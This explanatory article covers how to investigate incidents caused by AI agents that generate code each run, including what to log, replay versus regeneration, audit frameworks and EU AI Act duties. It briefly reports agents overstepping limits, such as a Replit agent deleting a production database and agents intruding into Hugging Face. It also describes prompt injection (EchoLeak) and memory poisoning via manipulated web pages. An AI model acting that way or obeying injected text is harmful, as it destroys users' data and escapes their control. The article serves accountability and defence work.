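# Investigating incidents caused by AI agents that write new code on every run

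## Why incidents are hard to reconstruct when the agent writes its own code

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools, such as a search engine, a database connection or a command line. Many agents have a tool that runs programs, and they write a new program whenever a task calls for one. Nobody reviews or releases this code before it runs. If it does damage, the investigator may have to find the only copy of a program that the agent will never write again.

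In July 2025, the coding assistant of the software platform Replit deleted a customer's production database. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI intruded into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage.

In this invented example, a company runs an agent every night to merge duplicate customer records, and the agent writes new Python code for the job each time. On one night in 300, the code deletes the records of 4,112 genuine customers. During that night's run (one execution of the agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action), the agent makes 40 model calls and executes 25 scripts. One document it reads contains an ambiguous line about "stale" accounts. The line is an obvious possible cause, but nothing so far connects it to the deletion.

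### The agent loop

The harness is the ordinary software between the model and its tools. It assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first gathers the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the working environment and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to run a script. The harness runs the script, adds the request and the script's output to the context, and sends the longer context back to the model. This repeats until the model responds with a final message, which can take hundreds of rounds.

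In each call, the model generates text one token (a short piece of text) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software serving the model picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. Each pick affects the probabilities for the tokens that follow, so a different pick in the third line of a script changes the probabilities for every line below it. Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but output still varies somewhat at temperature zero because of small numerical differences in how servers do the computation.

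Small differences add up over a run. If each of the 40 model calls in the customer example independently had a 90 percent chance of producing the same result again, the whole run would have about a 1.5 percent chance of repeating (0.9 to the power of 40). In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 programming tasks, with ten runs of each task per configuration. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to use different solution strategies. One agent solved 52.9 percent of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent on all five.

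However, scripts with different text can behave the same way. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which several models were given the same coding request 50 times. With one version of the request, Mistral Medium produced 50 distinct files and RNJ-1 produced two. The files differed only in variable names, whitespace and the wording of comments. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) points out that the same prompt can also yield structurally different programs. In the customer example, the 299 harmless nights therefore probably produced many different scripts, and a script is not suspicious just because it looks unlike the earlier ones.

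### What ordinary software forensics can take for granted

When conventional software deletes the wrong records, the code responsible is stored in a repository under a version number. An engineer can run that version with the same input on a copy of the database and usually reproduce the fault. Timing problems or changes in outside data sometimes prevent this, but the engineer can still study the code. In the customer example, the repository contains the harness and the standing instructions but not the script that deleted the customer records.

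That script may have been deleted along with the machine it ran on. Agents commonly run code in a container, an isolated environment that the provider creates and later deletes. According to the documentation for OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a tool that lets models write and run Python, a container expires after 20 minutes without use, and the provider then permanently discards its data. OpenAI also offers hosted sandboxes for agents, which it can delete after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals. Only copies of files in a designated output folder are kept. If nobody at the company noticed the missing customers until the office opened, either kind of container could have been deleted hours earlier.

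The transcript, the harness's step-by-step record of the run, normally includes the text of each script, since the model produced that text as output. But it may not include all the code that ran. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, an engineering post on agents that call their tools by writing code, describes agents saving working code as functions for later use. A three-line script in the transcript may call such a function, and the code that matters is then in another file. The same post recommends filtering data inside the execution environment, so that a script can fetch 10,000 spreadsheet rows and show the model only five. This saves money and protects private data, but it also means that the transcript can lack nearly all of the data a script handled.

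The context is hard to recover too. According to Bolin, when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the disk traces of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They found that it kept detailed transcripts but did not store the context as assembled for each model call. An investigator has to approximate that context from files that may have changed since. OpenClaw also keeps separate runtime logs, but a clean-up routine deletes those older than 24 hours.

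Running the agent again does not make up for these losses. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated the same reminder request, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file of periodic tasks. They attribute such differences to sampling, small changes in the context and outside services that respond differently over time. Configuration files, credential stores and directory layouts, however, stayed the same across their runs. An investigator can therefore treat the traces left by the harness much like those of any other program, but needs to be more careful with whatever the model chose or wrote.

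Existing forensic practice is still useful because its standards already cover evidence that disappears quickly and how to document who has handled it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) acknowledges this and argues for extending those standards to evidence such as prompts, retrieved documents, tool-call records and model versions.

### Four questions for the investigator

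An investigation of generated code has four questions to answer.

1. What code ran?
2. What did it change?
3. What caused the model to write it?
4. Who or what is answerable?

Investigators need different evidence to establish what code ran and what it changed, and answering one question can leave the other open. To establish what code ran, they need the exact text of the script, any saved functions it called and the versions of the libraries it used. The database's own logs and backups show what the script changed. Its printed output is a poor substitute, because a script that merges 4,112 duplicates and a script that deletes 4,112 customers can both print "4,112 records processed".

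The cause lies further back, in the context, the model and the randomness of sampling. Gruber and Hilgert suggest tracing each significant action back through the transcript to a user's message, a stored memory, a scheduled trigger or the model's own earlier reasoning. They then place the action on a scale: directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. The last category matters in practice because an investigator who finds the "stale" line in the context and a deletion some steps later knows the order of events but would need more evidence to call the line a cause.

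Answerability depends partly on facts outside the run, such as who gave the agent permission to delete records, who wrote the document, who built the harness and who trained the model. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) uses the Replit deletion to show that investigators can establish that the agent acted, but may not be able to recover who authorized the action, which policy applied or what reasoning led to it. The parties also have different access to evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify a company that deploys someone else's model as having grey-box access, meaning it holds logs, prompts and tool records but not the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or its training data. Such a company can often establish what its agent did but cannot test whether something in the training contributed.

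### Reconstruction, replay and regeneration

People often speak of "reproducing" an agent's failure, and the word covers three activities that place very different demands on the model.

Reconstruction means working out what happened from the run record, which is everything kept about the run: the transcript, the generated code, versions and settings, and independent logs of the effects. It doesn't require running any code. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) reconstructed 30 public incidents with three coding agents, setting out in order what the person expected, what the agent did, how the person noticed the problem and how they recovered. Public accounts often skipped steps, and the study marked these as unknown rather than guessing from how such incidents usually go. The same rule suits private investigations equally well.

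Replay means running the recorded steps again with the recorded model outputs, without calling the model. For the customer example, the investigator would restore a copy of the database from just before the run and execute the 25 saved scripts in order. If the same 4,112 customers disappear, that is strong evidence of what code ran and what it changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's model calls, tool calls and routing decisions and then serves the recorded results back. On six small recorded failures, full replay gave the same result in all 20 repetitions with no model calls. The test agents used a fixed stand-in for the model, so the experiment did not measure how often a live model would repeat itself, but full replay does not depend on that. Hidden inputs can still change the result. For example, a script may behave differently the second time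 if it reads the clock or uses a database table missing from the backup.

Regeneration means giving the model a recorded context again and letting it produce new output. In *NovaFabric*, a report on a recording system for agents, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) calls running an agent again "a new experiment, not a reproduction". According to *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), recording the random seed, the number that initializes the random choices, does not guarantee that a remote service or even a local installation will repeat exactly.

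A harmless result from regeneration therefore proves little. If each attempt had a 1 in 300 chance of producing a destructive script, ten attempts would all be harmless about 97 percent of the time. The true chance given that night's context could be lower, or it could be much higher, for instance if the "stale" document was absent on the other 299 nights. Regeneration can help estimate that chance, which is evidence about what caused the model to write the script, but it cannot show which script ran. The investigator has to use reconstruction and replay to find that out, and both depend on somebody having kept the record.

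### A framework for causes and evidence

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the possible causes of an incident into three kinds of factor. The framework draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts follow a chain from an organisation's practices down to an individual's error. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: training data and feedback, learning methods, the standing instructions and the harness. Contextual factors are specific to one use and include how the task was set, the tools available and the information the agent read. Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution that show in the agent's output. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as an analytic label and do not assume that agents have human-like minds.

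Applied to the customer example, the framework generates hypotheses and points to the evidence that would test each of them.

| Kind of factor | Possible factor in the customer example | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The harness allowed bulk deletion without a limit or a confirmation | Harness code and change log for that night |
| System | The standing instructions did not define a duplicate | The exact instructions in force |
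| Contextual | The document's line about "stale" accounts was open to a harmful reading | Full text of the document as the agent received it |
| Contextual | The agent's database account had more permissions than merging needs | Permission settings at the time of the run |
| Cognitive | The agent treated inactivity as proof of duplication | Generated scripts and any chain of thought |

Several rows can be true at once, and each suggests a different fix. Rewriting the document would remove one trigger, while limiting deletions would also reduce the damage from triggers that nobody has found yet. The framework does not account for chance. Two runs can share every system and contextual factor and still end differently because of sampling, which matters a good deal for a failure seen on one night in 300.

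Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of information to help decide between hypotheses. Activity logs cover the inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the harness. System documentation and access cover model versions, change logs and settings and, in severe cases, supervised access to the model. Tool information covers what each tool could do, its version, its state before and after use, and any errors. Most of these items help with only one kind of factor, as tool information does with contextual factors. The model's responses and its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts) help with all three kinds of factor, although they caution that the chain of thought does not always reflect the reasoning behind an action.

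Ezell and colleagues' case study examined EchoLeak without such records. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant reveal confidential data. From public advisories, they could identify a likely factor of each kind: filters that missed the malicious input, an inbox that accepted email from strangers, and a failure in how the model handled the hidden commands. They could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish those commands from the user's requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway.

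## What to record for each run

Before anything goes wrong, the company in the customer example has to decide what its harness will record, because an investigator cannot add a missing field afterwards. The agent's final message is the easiest thing to keep, but it is nearly useless as evidence. The model bases it on the script's printed output, which can look the same for a merge and a deletion.

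A usable run record has a separate entry for every model call, script, execution and side effect. Each entry includes the run's identifier and the identifier of the entry that led to it. Someone investigating why a customer's data is missing can then trace the database change back through the execution and the script to the model call.

### The fields

| Entry | Field | Question it helps to answer |
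|---|---|---|
| Model call | Exact context as sent, with standing instructions and tool descriptions | What caused the model to write the code |
| Model call | Model requested, and model and version that responded | Cause; who is answerable |
| Model call | Sampling settings and seed | Cause |
| Model call | Raw output, with any chain of thought | What code ran; cause |
| Model call | Token probabilities, where the provider returns them | Cause |
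| Script | Source text and its hash, including any saved functions it calls | What code ran |
| Script | Interpreter and package versions | What code ran |
| Script | Parent call (the model call that produced it) | Cause |
| Execution | Arguments, environment variables, input files and start time | What code ran; what it changed |
| Execution | Printed output and exit status | What it changed; cause of later steps |
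| Execution | Account, permissions and any approval | Who is answerable |
| Side effect | Object changed, with its state before and after | What the code changed |

The harness should save the assembled context immediately before sending it. If it saves only the parts, the investigator has to approximate the whole, as Gruber and Hilgert did with OpenClaw. The harness should also record both the model name it requested and the one the provider returned, because a provider can answer a request for a general name, such as "gpt-4", with a dated version, such as "gpt-4-0613". If the provider switched versions between two nights, only the returned name would show it.

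Sampling settings and the seed matter, even though they do not make a run repeatable, because regenerating output at a different temperature gives the wrong estimate of how likely the original output was. Token probabilities show how close a particular choice was. If the model gave "DELETE" a probability of 0.55 and "UPDATE" 0.40 at the decisive point in the script, another draw could easily have produced "UPDATE". A probability of 0.999 for "DELETE" would mean that the preceding text had almost determined the choice. Because that text includes tokens the model had already chosen, the token's probability is not the chance of a deletion over the whole run.

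Some harnesses repair or reformat a model's output before running it. Investigators can detect such a change by comparing the hash of the script in the raw output with the hash of the file that ran. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and any change to the text changes the hash.

The exit status is a number that a program returns when it finishes, by convention zero for success. A script that deletes the wrong customer records without an error also returns zero, so the status is more useful when a script stops halfway, for instance after deleting the old records but before writing the merged ones.

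Evidence of side effects should come from the system that changed. The database can save a copy of each row before deleting it, which also lets the company restore the row. A sent email has no earlier state to restore, so the record should include the full message and its recipients.

### What standard tracing records by default

Many companies already trace their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what a program did and when. Its conventions for generative AI specify fields for model calls and tool calls. The project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they still had "Development" status and no official release in August.

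OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the version from before the move, roughly divides the fields into facts about a call and the content of the call. The default fields include the model requested, the model that responded, the temperature and other sampling settings, the number of tokens, and the seed if the request contained one. For a tool call, they include the tool's name and an identifier.

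Capturing content is opt-in. Content covers the standing instructions, the messages sent to the model, its output, the tool definitions, the arguments and results of tool calls, and the retrieved documents. Under the conventions, tracing tools should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. Wang reports that content capture was still opt-in in August.

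With the defaults, the company in the customer example would have a trace of 40 model calls and 25 executions, with their timings and token counts. The trace would contain none of the scripts, because each script's text is an argument to a tool call, and the defaults omit those arguments. Opting in would add the scripts and most of the context, although the conventions allow tools to truncate messages. For retrieved documents, the conventions require only an identifier and a relevance score. If somebody had edited the document with the "stale" line since the run, the identifier would lead the investigator to the new wording. The conventions have no field for token probabilities, or for the state of a database before and after a tool call.

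### Where the harness loses evidence

A full log of model and tool calls can leave out how a piece of text got into the context or why it disappeared. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) traces this problem to the points where a harness moves information between the context, the session's history, long-term memory and the outside environment. It identifies eight such transfers and specifies a record for each.

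| Transfer | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A document or tool result enters the context | Source, hash, trust and sensitivity labels, tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rule files, tool descriptions and memories | Hash of each item, and which memories the harness admitted |
| Compaction | The harness shortens older history | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full transcript |
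| Memory write | The agent saves information for later runs | Source text, writer, level of authority, result of any check |
| Consolidation | The harness merges or rewrites memories | Source entries, level of authority, entries replaced or revoked |
| Action | The agent changes something outside | Tool, arguments, origin of the inputs, approval and how often the agent has used it |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Snapshots restored, server cache identifier, effects already committed |
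| Delegation | The agent passes a task to another agent | Task, inputs, permissions passed on, result returned |

Compaction can mislead an investigator. In one test suite that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction methods kept on average only 17 percent of the constraints that users had set. Suppose the customer task had said "merge, never delete", but the harness dropped that instruction when it compacted the history, before the model wrote the script that caused the incident. The transcript would still contain the instruction near the top, so an investigator might conclude that the model had ignored it. An ignored instruction and a dropped one need different fixes, and only a record of what compaction dropped lets an investigator tell which occurred. A harness can also extract the constraints before compacting and keep them fixed, which preserved most of them in the same tests.

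Memory carries the problem across runs. Shah and Kathrotia describe a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden in it and later followed them on other websites. The transcript of the later run would not show where those instructions came from. Consolidation can then remove the limits that a source placed on a memory, so that a passing remark reads like a rule. In another study they cite, this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In the customer example, the "stale" line might have entered the agent's memory weeks before the deletion. The investigator would need the entry's source and the earlier run's record to find out.

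In some systems, even the exact context does not include everything that influenced the model. Servers store intermediate calculations in a KV cache to avoid processing the same text twice. If a harness abandons some work and rolls back, the cache may still hold calculations based on the discarded text. In tests on models with downloadable weights, these leftovers changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained that text. Shah and Kathrotia expect the fault mainly in sessions that keep their state on the server between turns. A company that rents its model usually cannot inspect the cache, and they suggest that its harness at least record that the cache could not be inspected.

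The researchers tested their records on 240 multi-step runs and planted faults in half of them. Using the full records, an automated trace back through the run found the exact step where the fault began in 98.3 percent of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7 percent using only a log of tool calls and 10.8 percent using standard OpenTelemetry traces. Removing the fields that link each piece of text to its source reduced the success rate with the full records from 98.3 to 48.3 percent. Since the same researchers chose both the fields and the faults, the high score shows mainly that the records work for failures somebody has foreseen. The drop after removing the links is more informative because it shows how much the tracing depended on them.

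When an agent runs a generated script, the harness may record only one tool call, even if the script makes thousands of changes, so the field list has separate entries for side effects.

### When a record is complete enough

A company also needs a way to tell whether its record would support a finding. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) say an auditor has to identify an action and its context, judge whether it complied with policy, name a responsible party, and give assurance that the evidence is sound. They derive five conditions from these requirements and provide measures for each.

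- **Action recoverability** asks whether the record includes each relevant action, and what share of the required fields it has for each. A log that notes a database call but omits the query passes the first test and fails the second.
- **Lifecycle coverage** is the share of the run's phases that the record covers, including retries, approvals and handoffs.
- **Policy checkability** is the share of policies for which the record allows a verdict of "complied" or "violated".
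- **Responsibility attribution** is the share of actions with a full chain from the user through the agent to the tool.
- **Evidence integrity** grades the protection against later changes to the record, from none to digital signatures.

When checking a policy that depends on a field no relevant entry contains, the verdict is "undecidable", however many events the log holds. Suppose the company requires approval for bulk deletions but its harness has no field for approvals. The record cannot show whether the agent broke the rule. An empty approval field is better but still ambiguous, because either nobody approved the deletion or the harness failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity for phases of a run. They suggest explicit markers for entering and leaving each phase, and consider the measurement problem unsolved.

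Their evidence that current systems fall short is indirect, because it comes from a security scan that did not measure how complete the logs were. The automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 percent of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a harness can pass unchecked commands to a server and still log every one accurately.

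Nian and colleagues also tested what can be recovered when logs are missing. Their method uses a secret key to slightly bias each agent's choice of tokens, which leaves a statistical mark in the text. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens correctly. It also recovered the order of the agents' passages with a similarity score of 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, attribution accuracy was only 21.5 to 24.5 percent, compared with 0 to 4.2 percent for the alternatives.

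The method can help when several agents contribute to one document and somebody copies it without its history. But it has to be in place before the text is generated, and it cannot restore a missing query or approval. It would add almost nothing in the customer example, where one agent wrote every script. Nian and colleagues built all the tools behind their evidence themselves, and they have not yet fully audited one deployed system using all five conditions.

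### Connecting the entries

With every field recorded, the customer run has more than 4,000 entries, most of which each cover the deletion of one customer, and the investigator has to find the path through them that led to the incident. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose arranging the entries as a graph called Agent-BOM, short for "agent bill of materials". An ordinary software bill of materials lists a program's components, and Agent-BOM also includes what happened when the agent used them.

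The graph has two layers. The static layer contains what exists before the run, such as the model, instructions, tools, code and long-term memory. The runtime layer contains external inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations. Links show how components depend on one another, how one runtime state led to the next, when an action used a tool or wrote to memory, and what passed between agents. Each item can carry security attributes, such as its source, trust level, permissions and whether a user confirmed it.

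Li and colleagues designed the graph to show where a risk entered, how it developed, whether it persisted, whether it spread to other agents, why it led to a dangerous action, and what harm resulted. An audit starts from a suspicious item, follows the links backward to its origin and forward to its effects, and checks the attributes along the path against a rule. In the customer example, the backward search would lead from the deletion to the script, the context and the document with the "stale" line. A forward search from that document might find a memory entry that other nightly runs have also read.

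They built the graph from live runs of OpenClaw and reconstructed four staged attacks, including one in which poisoned memory crossed from one session to another. These case studies show that the graph can represent a known chain of events. It is harder to use when the investigator doesn't know what happened, because some of the links are interpretations. For example, the log shows only that the "stale" line was in the context, so a link from that line to the script is a hypothesis. The reasoning and decision items are similarly weak wherever they rest on the model's own account. The company should therefore keep the raw entries as the primary record and treat the graph as an index that another investigator could rebuild from them.

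### Storage and delay

Storing every context whole takes little space, even though each one repeats nearly all of the one before. If the contexts of the 40 model calls grow steadily from 10,000 to 90,000 tokens, they average 50,000 tokens and total 2 million. At 4 bytes a token, that is about 8 MB for the night.

Most of this is duplication. If each context only adds text to the end of the previous one, the last context contains all the others. Storing only the last context takes 90,000 × 4 bytes, or about 0.36 MB. For each call, the harness only needs to record where the context ended and a hash to confirm that the rebuilt text is exact. Over 300 nights, the total is about 108 MB instead of 2.4 GB.

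The gap widens with longer runs. A run with twice as many calls, and the same context growth per call, would take about 29 MB if the harness stored each call's full context, but 0.69 MB if it stored shared text once. When compaction rewrites the history, the harness has to store the rewritten version as new text.

Other fields can take more space than the contexts. If each call produced 1,000 tokens and the harness stored the 20 most likely candidates for each token at 8 bytes per candidate, token probabilities would add 6.4 MB a night. The earlier state of the 4,112 deleted customers would take about 8 MB at 2 KB per record. The transfer records that Shah and Kathrotia propose are much smaller, averaging 524 bytes, so one for each of the 40 contexts, 25 actions and 25 results would total about 47 KB. Screenshots are the main exception. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand transfers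 could take hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes for agents that operate a graphical interface.

Recording also slows the agent only slightly. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, writing a record and making simple checks took a median of 82 microseconds for compaction and at most 22 for the other transfers. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a tool that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record. They report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99 percent of cases. With the median delay on each, the 25 executions in the customer example would take about 0.2 seconds longer in total, while a single model call typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds. Checks that call a model, for instance to see whether a summary has preserved the user's constraints, take much longer. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and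 wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls.

### Secrets and personal data

For a text-based agent like this one, then, storage is a weak reason for leaving content out. A stronger reason is that the content is sensitive. The contexts in the customer example include names and addresses, a script may contain a database password, and the saved earlier state consists of the full records of 4,112 people. A log with all of this is a second customer database, and engineers may open it every day to investigate slow responses. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with the principle of data minimization in laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They list possible remedies but do not establish which would preserve enough detail for an audit.

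Passwords and access keys are easier to handle, because an investigator rarely needs their values. The harness can pass a credential directly to the environment where the script runs, which keeps it out of the model's context, and log only the credential's identifier. The identifier is enough to show whose permissions the script used. If a secret reaches the log anyway, a scanner can replace it with a marker so that the investigator knows something was removed.

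Redacting personal data also removes evidence. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, which are fingerprints that only someone with a secret key can compute. Someone reading the log without the key cannot check a guessed email address against the hashes. The same address still produces the same hash, so the investigator can see when two records share an address. But a script that looks for duplicates may have matched "Jon Smith" with "John Smith" because the names are similar, and their hashes are unrelated, so the investigator needs the original names to replay the script.

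Full capture therefore needs a separate, encrypted store for the content, with only references and hashes in the everyday log. OpenTelemetry recommends external storage for production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, partly because it allows separate access controls. Engineers could then see timings and errors, but they would need a second person's approval to open a context, and each opening would be logged. Encryption limits who can read the data, but the company still holds all of it and is responsible for it.

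Tiered retention reduces how much data the company keeps. It might keep scripts, versions and hashes for two years but delete contexts and saved customer records after 90 days, unless someone reports an incident first. An investigator who learned of the deletion after six months could still establish what code ran, but would have much less evidence of why the model wrote it. If the document's author still had a copy, the investigator could use the hash to check whether it was the exact text the agent had read. The law sets minimum retention periods for some systems.

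Long-term memory needs an exception to the 90-day limit. If the agent saved a note about "stale" accounts in January and still reads it in December, the text that led to the note helps explain what the agent does in December. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keeping the source text for as long as the memory exists. A company following this advice can delete old contexts on schedule only if it also deletes the memories drawn from them.

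## Laws and standards on logs and incident reports

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months for some agents, so deleting those agents' contexts after 90 days could be too soon. For most systems, however, the Act does not list what the logs must contain, so a company could keep its logs for the full period and still lack the script that deleted its customer records.

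The logging and retention duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I.

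### Which agents count as high-risk

These duties cover only high-risk systems. The European Commission says that agents are not a separate category and that the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent is therefore high-risk on the same two grounds as any other AI system. The first is that it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment before sale, or a safety component of one. The second is that it has a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or scoring people's credit.

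The provider's description of a system largely determines whether it counts as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its documents present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. The guidelines will not be binding, even when final. The law firm Gowling WLG says regulators may treat connected agents as one system, in which case splitting a high-risk task between several agents would not avoid the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

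Merging customer records is not an Annex III use, so the agent in the customer example most likely falls outside these rules. A similar agent at a recruitment firm might also be exempt, because the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and its recitals give detecting duplicate applications as an example. However, the exemption may not cover an agent with permission to delete applicants' records, since that goes beyond detecting duplicates and Gowling WLG describes the exemption as narrow.

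The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains several other exclusions that matter for agents. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, systems built and used solely for scientific research, or people who use an agent privately. It also excludes testing before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

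A company that puts a high-risk agent into service before the duties start is also exempt from them until it significantly changes the agent's design. An agent that writes a different script every night probably doesn't trigger the duties by doing so, because its design always allowed for it. Replacing the model or adding a tool that gives the agent new powers might. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

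### Would the legal minimum include the script?

The agent would be high-risk if the company were a recruitment firm and the agent ranked job applicants as well as merging their 4,112 records.

Article 12 requires that such a system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its day-to-day operation. The level of traceability must be appropriate to the system's intended purpose.

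Only remote biometric identification systems have a list of minimum log fields. They must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

The legal minimum might not include the scripts' text, because the Article's wording does not settle the matter. The recruitment firm could argue that a log without that text, like OpenTelemetry's default trace, is enough to monitor the agent's operation, and that its harness is technically able to save scripts even if nobody switched that option on. An authority could reply that nobody can identify the risk in an agent that writes code without seeing the code. The authority's reading fits the Article's purpose better.

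The appliedAI Institute's engineering guidance, *Record-Keeping*, interprets Article 12 as calling for a log entry, with metadata, for each inference (each time the model produces output). It says this would help identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. Such a log could lead an investigator to the "stale" line, but it might omit a saved function that the script called.

### Keeping logs and deleting them

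The six-month minimum applies to both providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority. A firm that builds a harness around a rented model for its own use is probably both.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. If the contexts count as logs, deleting them after 90 days would be about three months too early.

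Both duties cover logs only "to the extent" they are under the company's control. OpenAI's short-lived containers may never have been under the recruitment firm's control, and the same could be true of records that exist only on a model vendor's servers. If the vendor's terms said that it deletes requests and responses after 30 days, the firm's six-month duty would not extend that period. The vendor may not have a retention duty either, because Article 19 applies to providers of high-risk systems and the vendor may have supplied only the model. Under this wording, a company also has a reason not to keep its own copy, since it then has less to retain. A company that wants to be able to investigate incidents should not rely on the vendor's copy.

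The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. The AI Act allows the GDPR to override the six-month minimum for keeping logs. The GDPR, in turn, exempts data that a company must keep by law from the right to erasure. Each law thus partly defers to the other, but in practice a specific logging duty gives the recruitment firm a good reason to keep applicants' data for six months. The firm needs its own justification for anything longer, such as a two-year archive of scripts that contain names.

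The original company would find it harder to justify keeping full contexts, even for 90 days. Its agent is probably not high-risk, so it has no logging duty under the AI Act to cite. It would have to rely on its own need to investigate faults and secure its systems. Keeping the content in a separate encrypted store and extending the period only for runs under investigation would make the retention easier to defend.

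Six months can also be too short, because the period starts when the system creates the log and an incident may be discovered only after it ends. If an applicant complained seven months after the incident, the firm might have to report it after already deleting the logs. The requirement of an "appropriate" period could support a longer minimum for faults that tend to surface slowly, but the Act gives no figure for this.

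### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
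- serious harm to property or the environment.

Deleting 4,112 applicants' records does not clearly meet the definition. The strongest argument that it does would be that the loss breached the firm's duties to protect applicants' personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The GDPR has separate rules for reporting lost personal data, which apply whether or not an agent is high-risk. The original company is more likely to have a duty to report under those rules.

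The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, even if it does not know why the model wrote the script. The report is usually due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, and the provider can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that uses someone else's system must immediately tell that system's provider and then the authorities.

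Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before carrying out an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider does not have to wait for permission. For an agent, such alterations could include clearing its memory, rewriting its standing instructions or switching to another model to see whether the fault recurs. Experimenting on a copy would leave the original intact.

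The wording does not make it entirely clear whether the rule covers repairs, which alter the system but are not investigations. As Latham & Watkins describe the Commission's draft guidance, the rule is broader, and a provider may not make any change during the investigation that could affect the analysis without informing the authorities. The cautious course is to stop the nightly job, which a deployer may have to do anyway if the agent presents a risk, and to notify the authorities before changing anything else.

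Article 73 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It is therefore hard to see which agents could trigger a report before December 2027.

### California and New York

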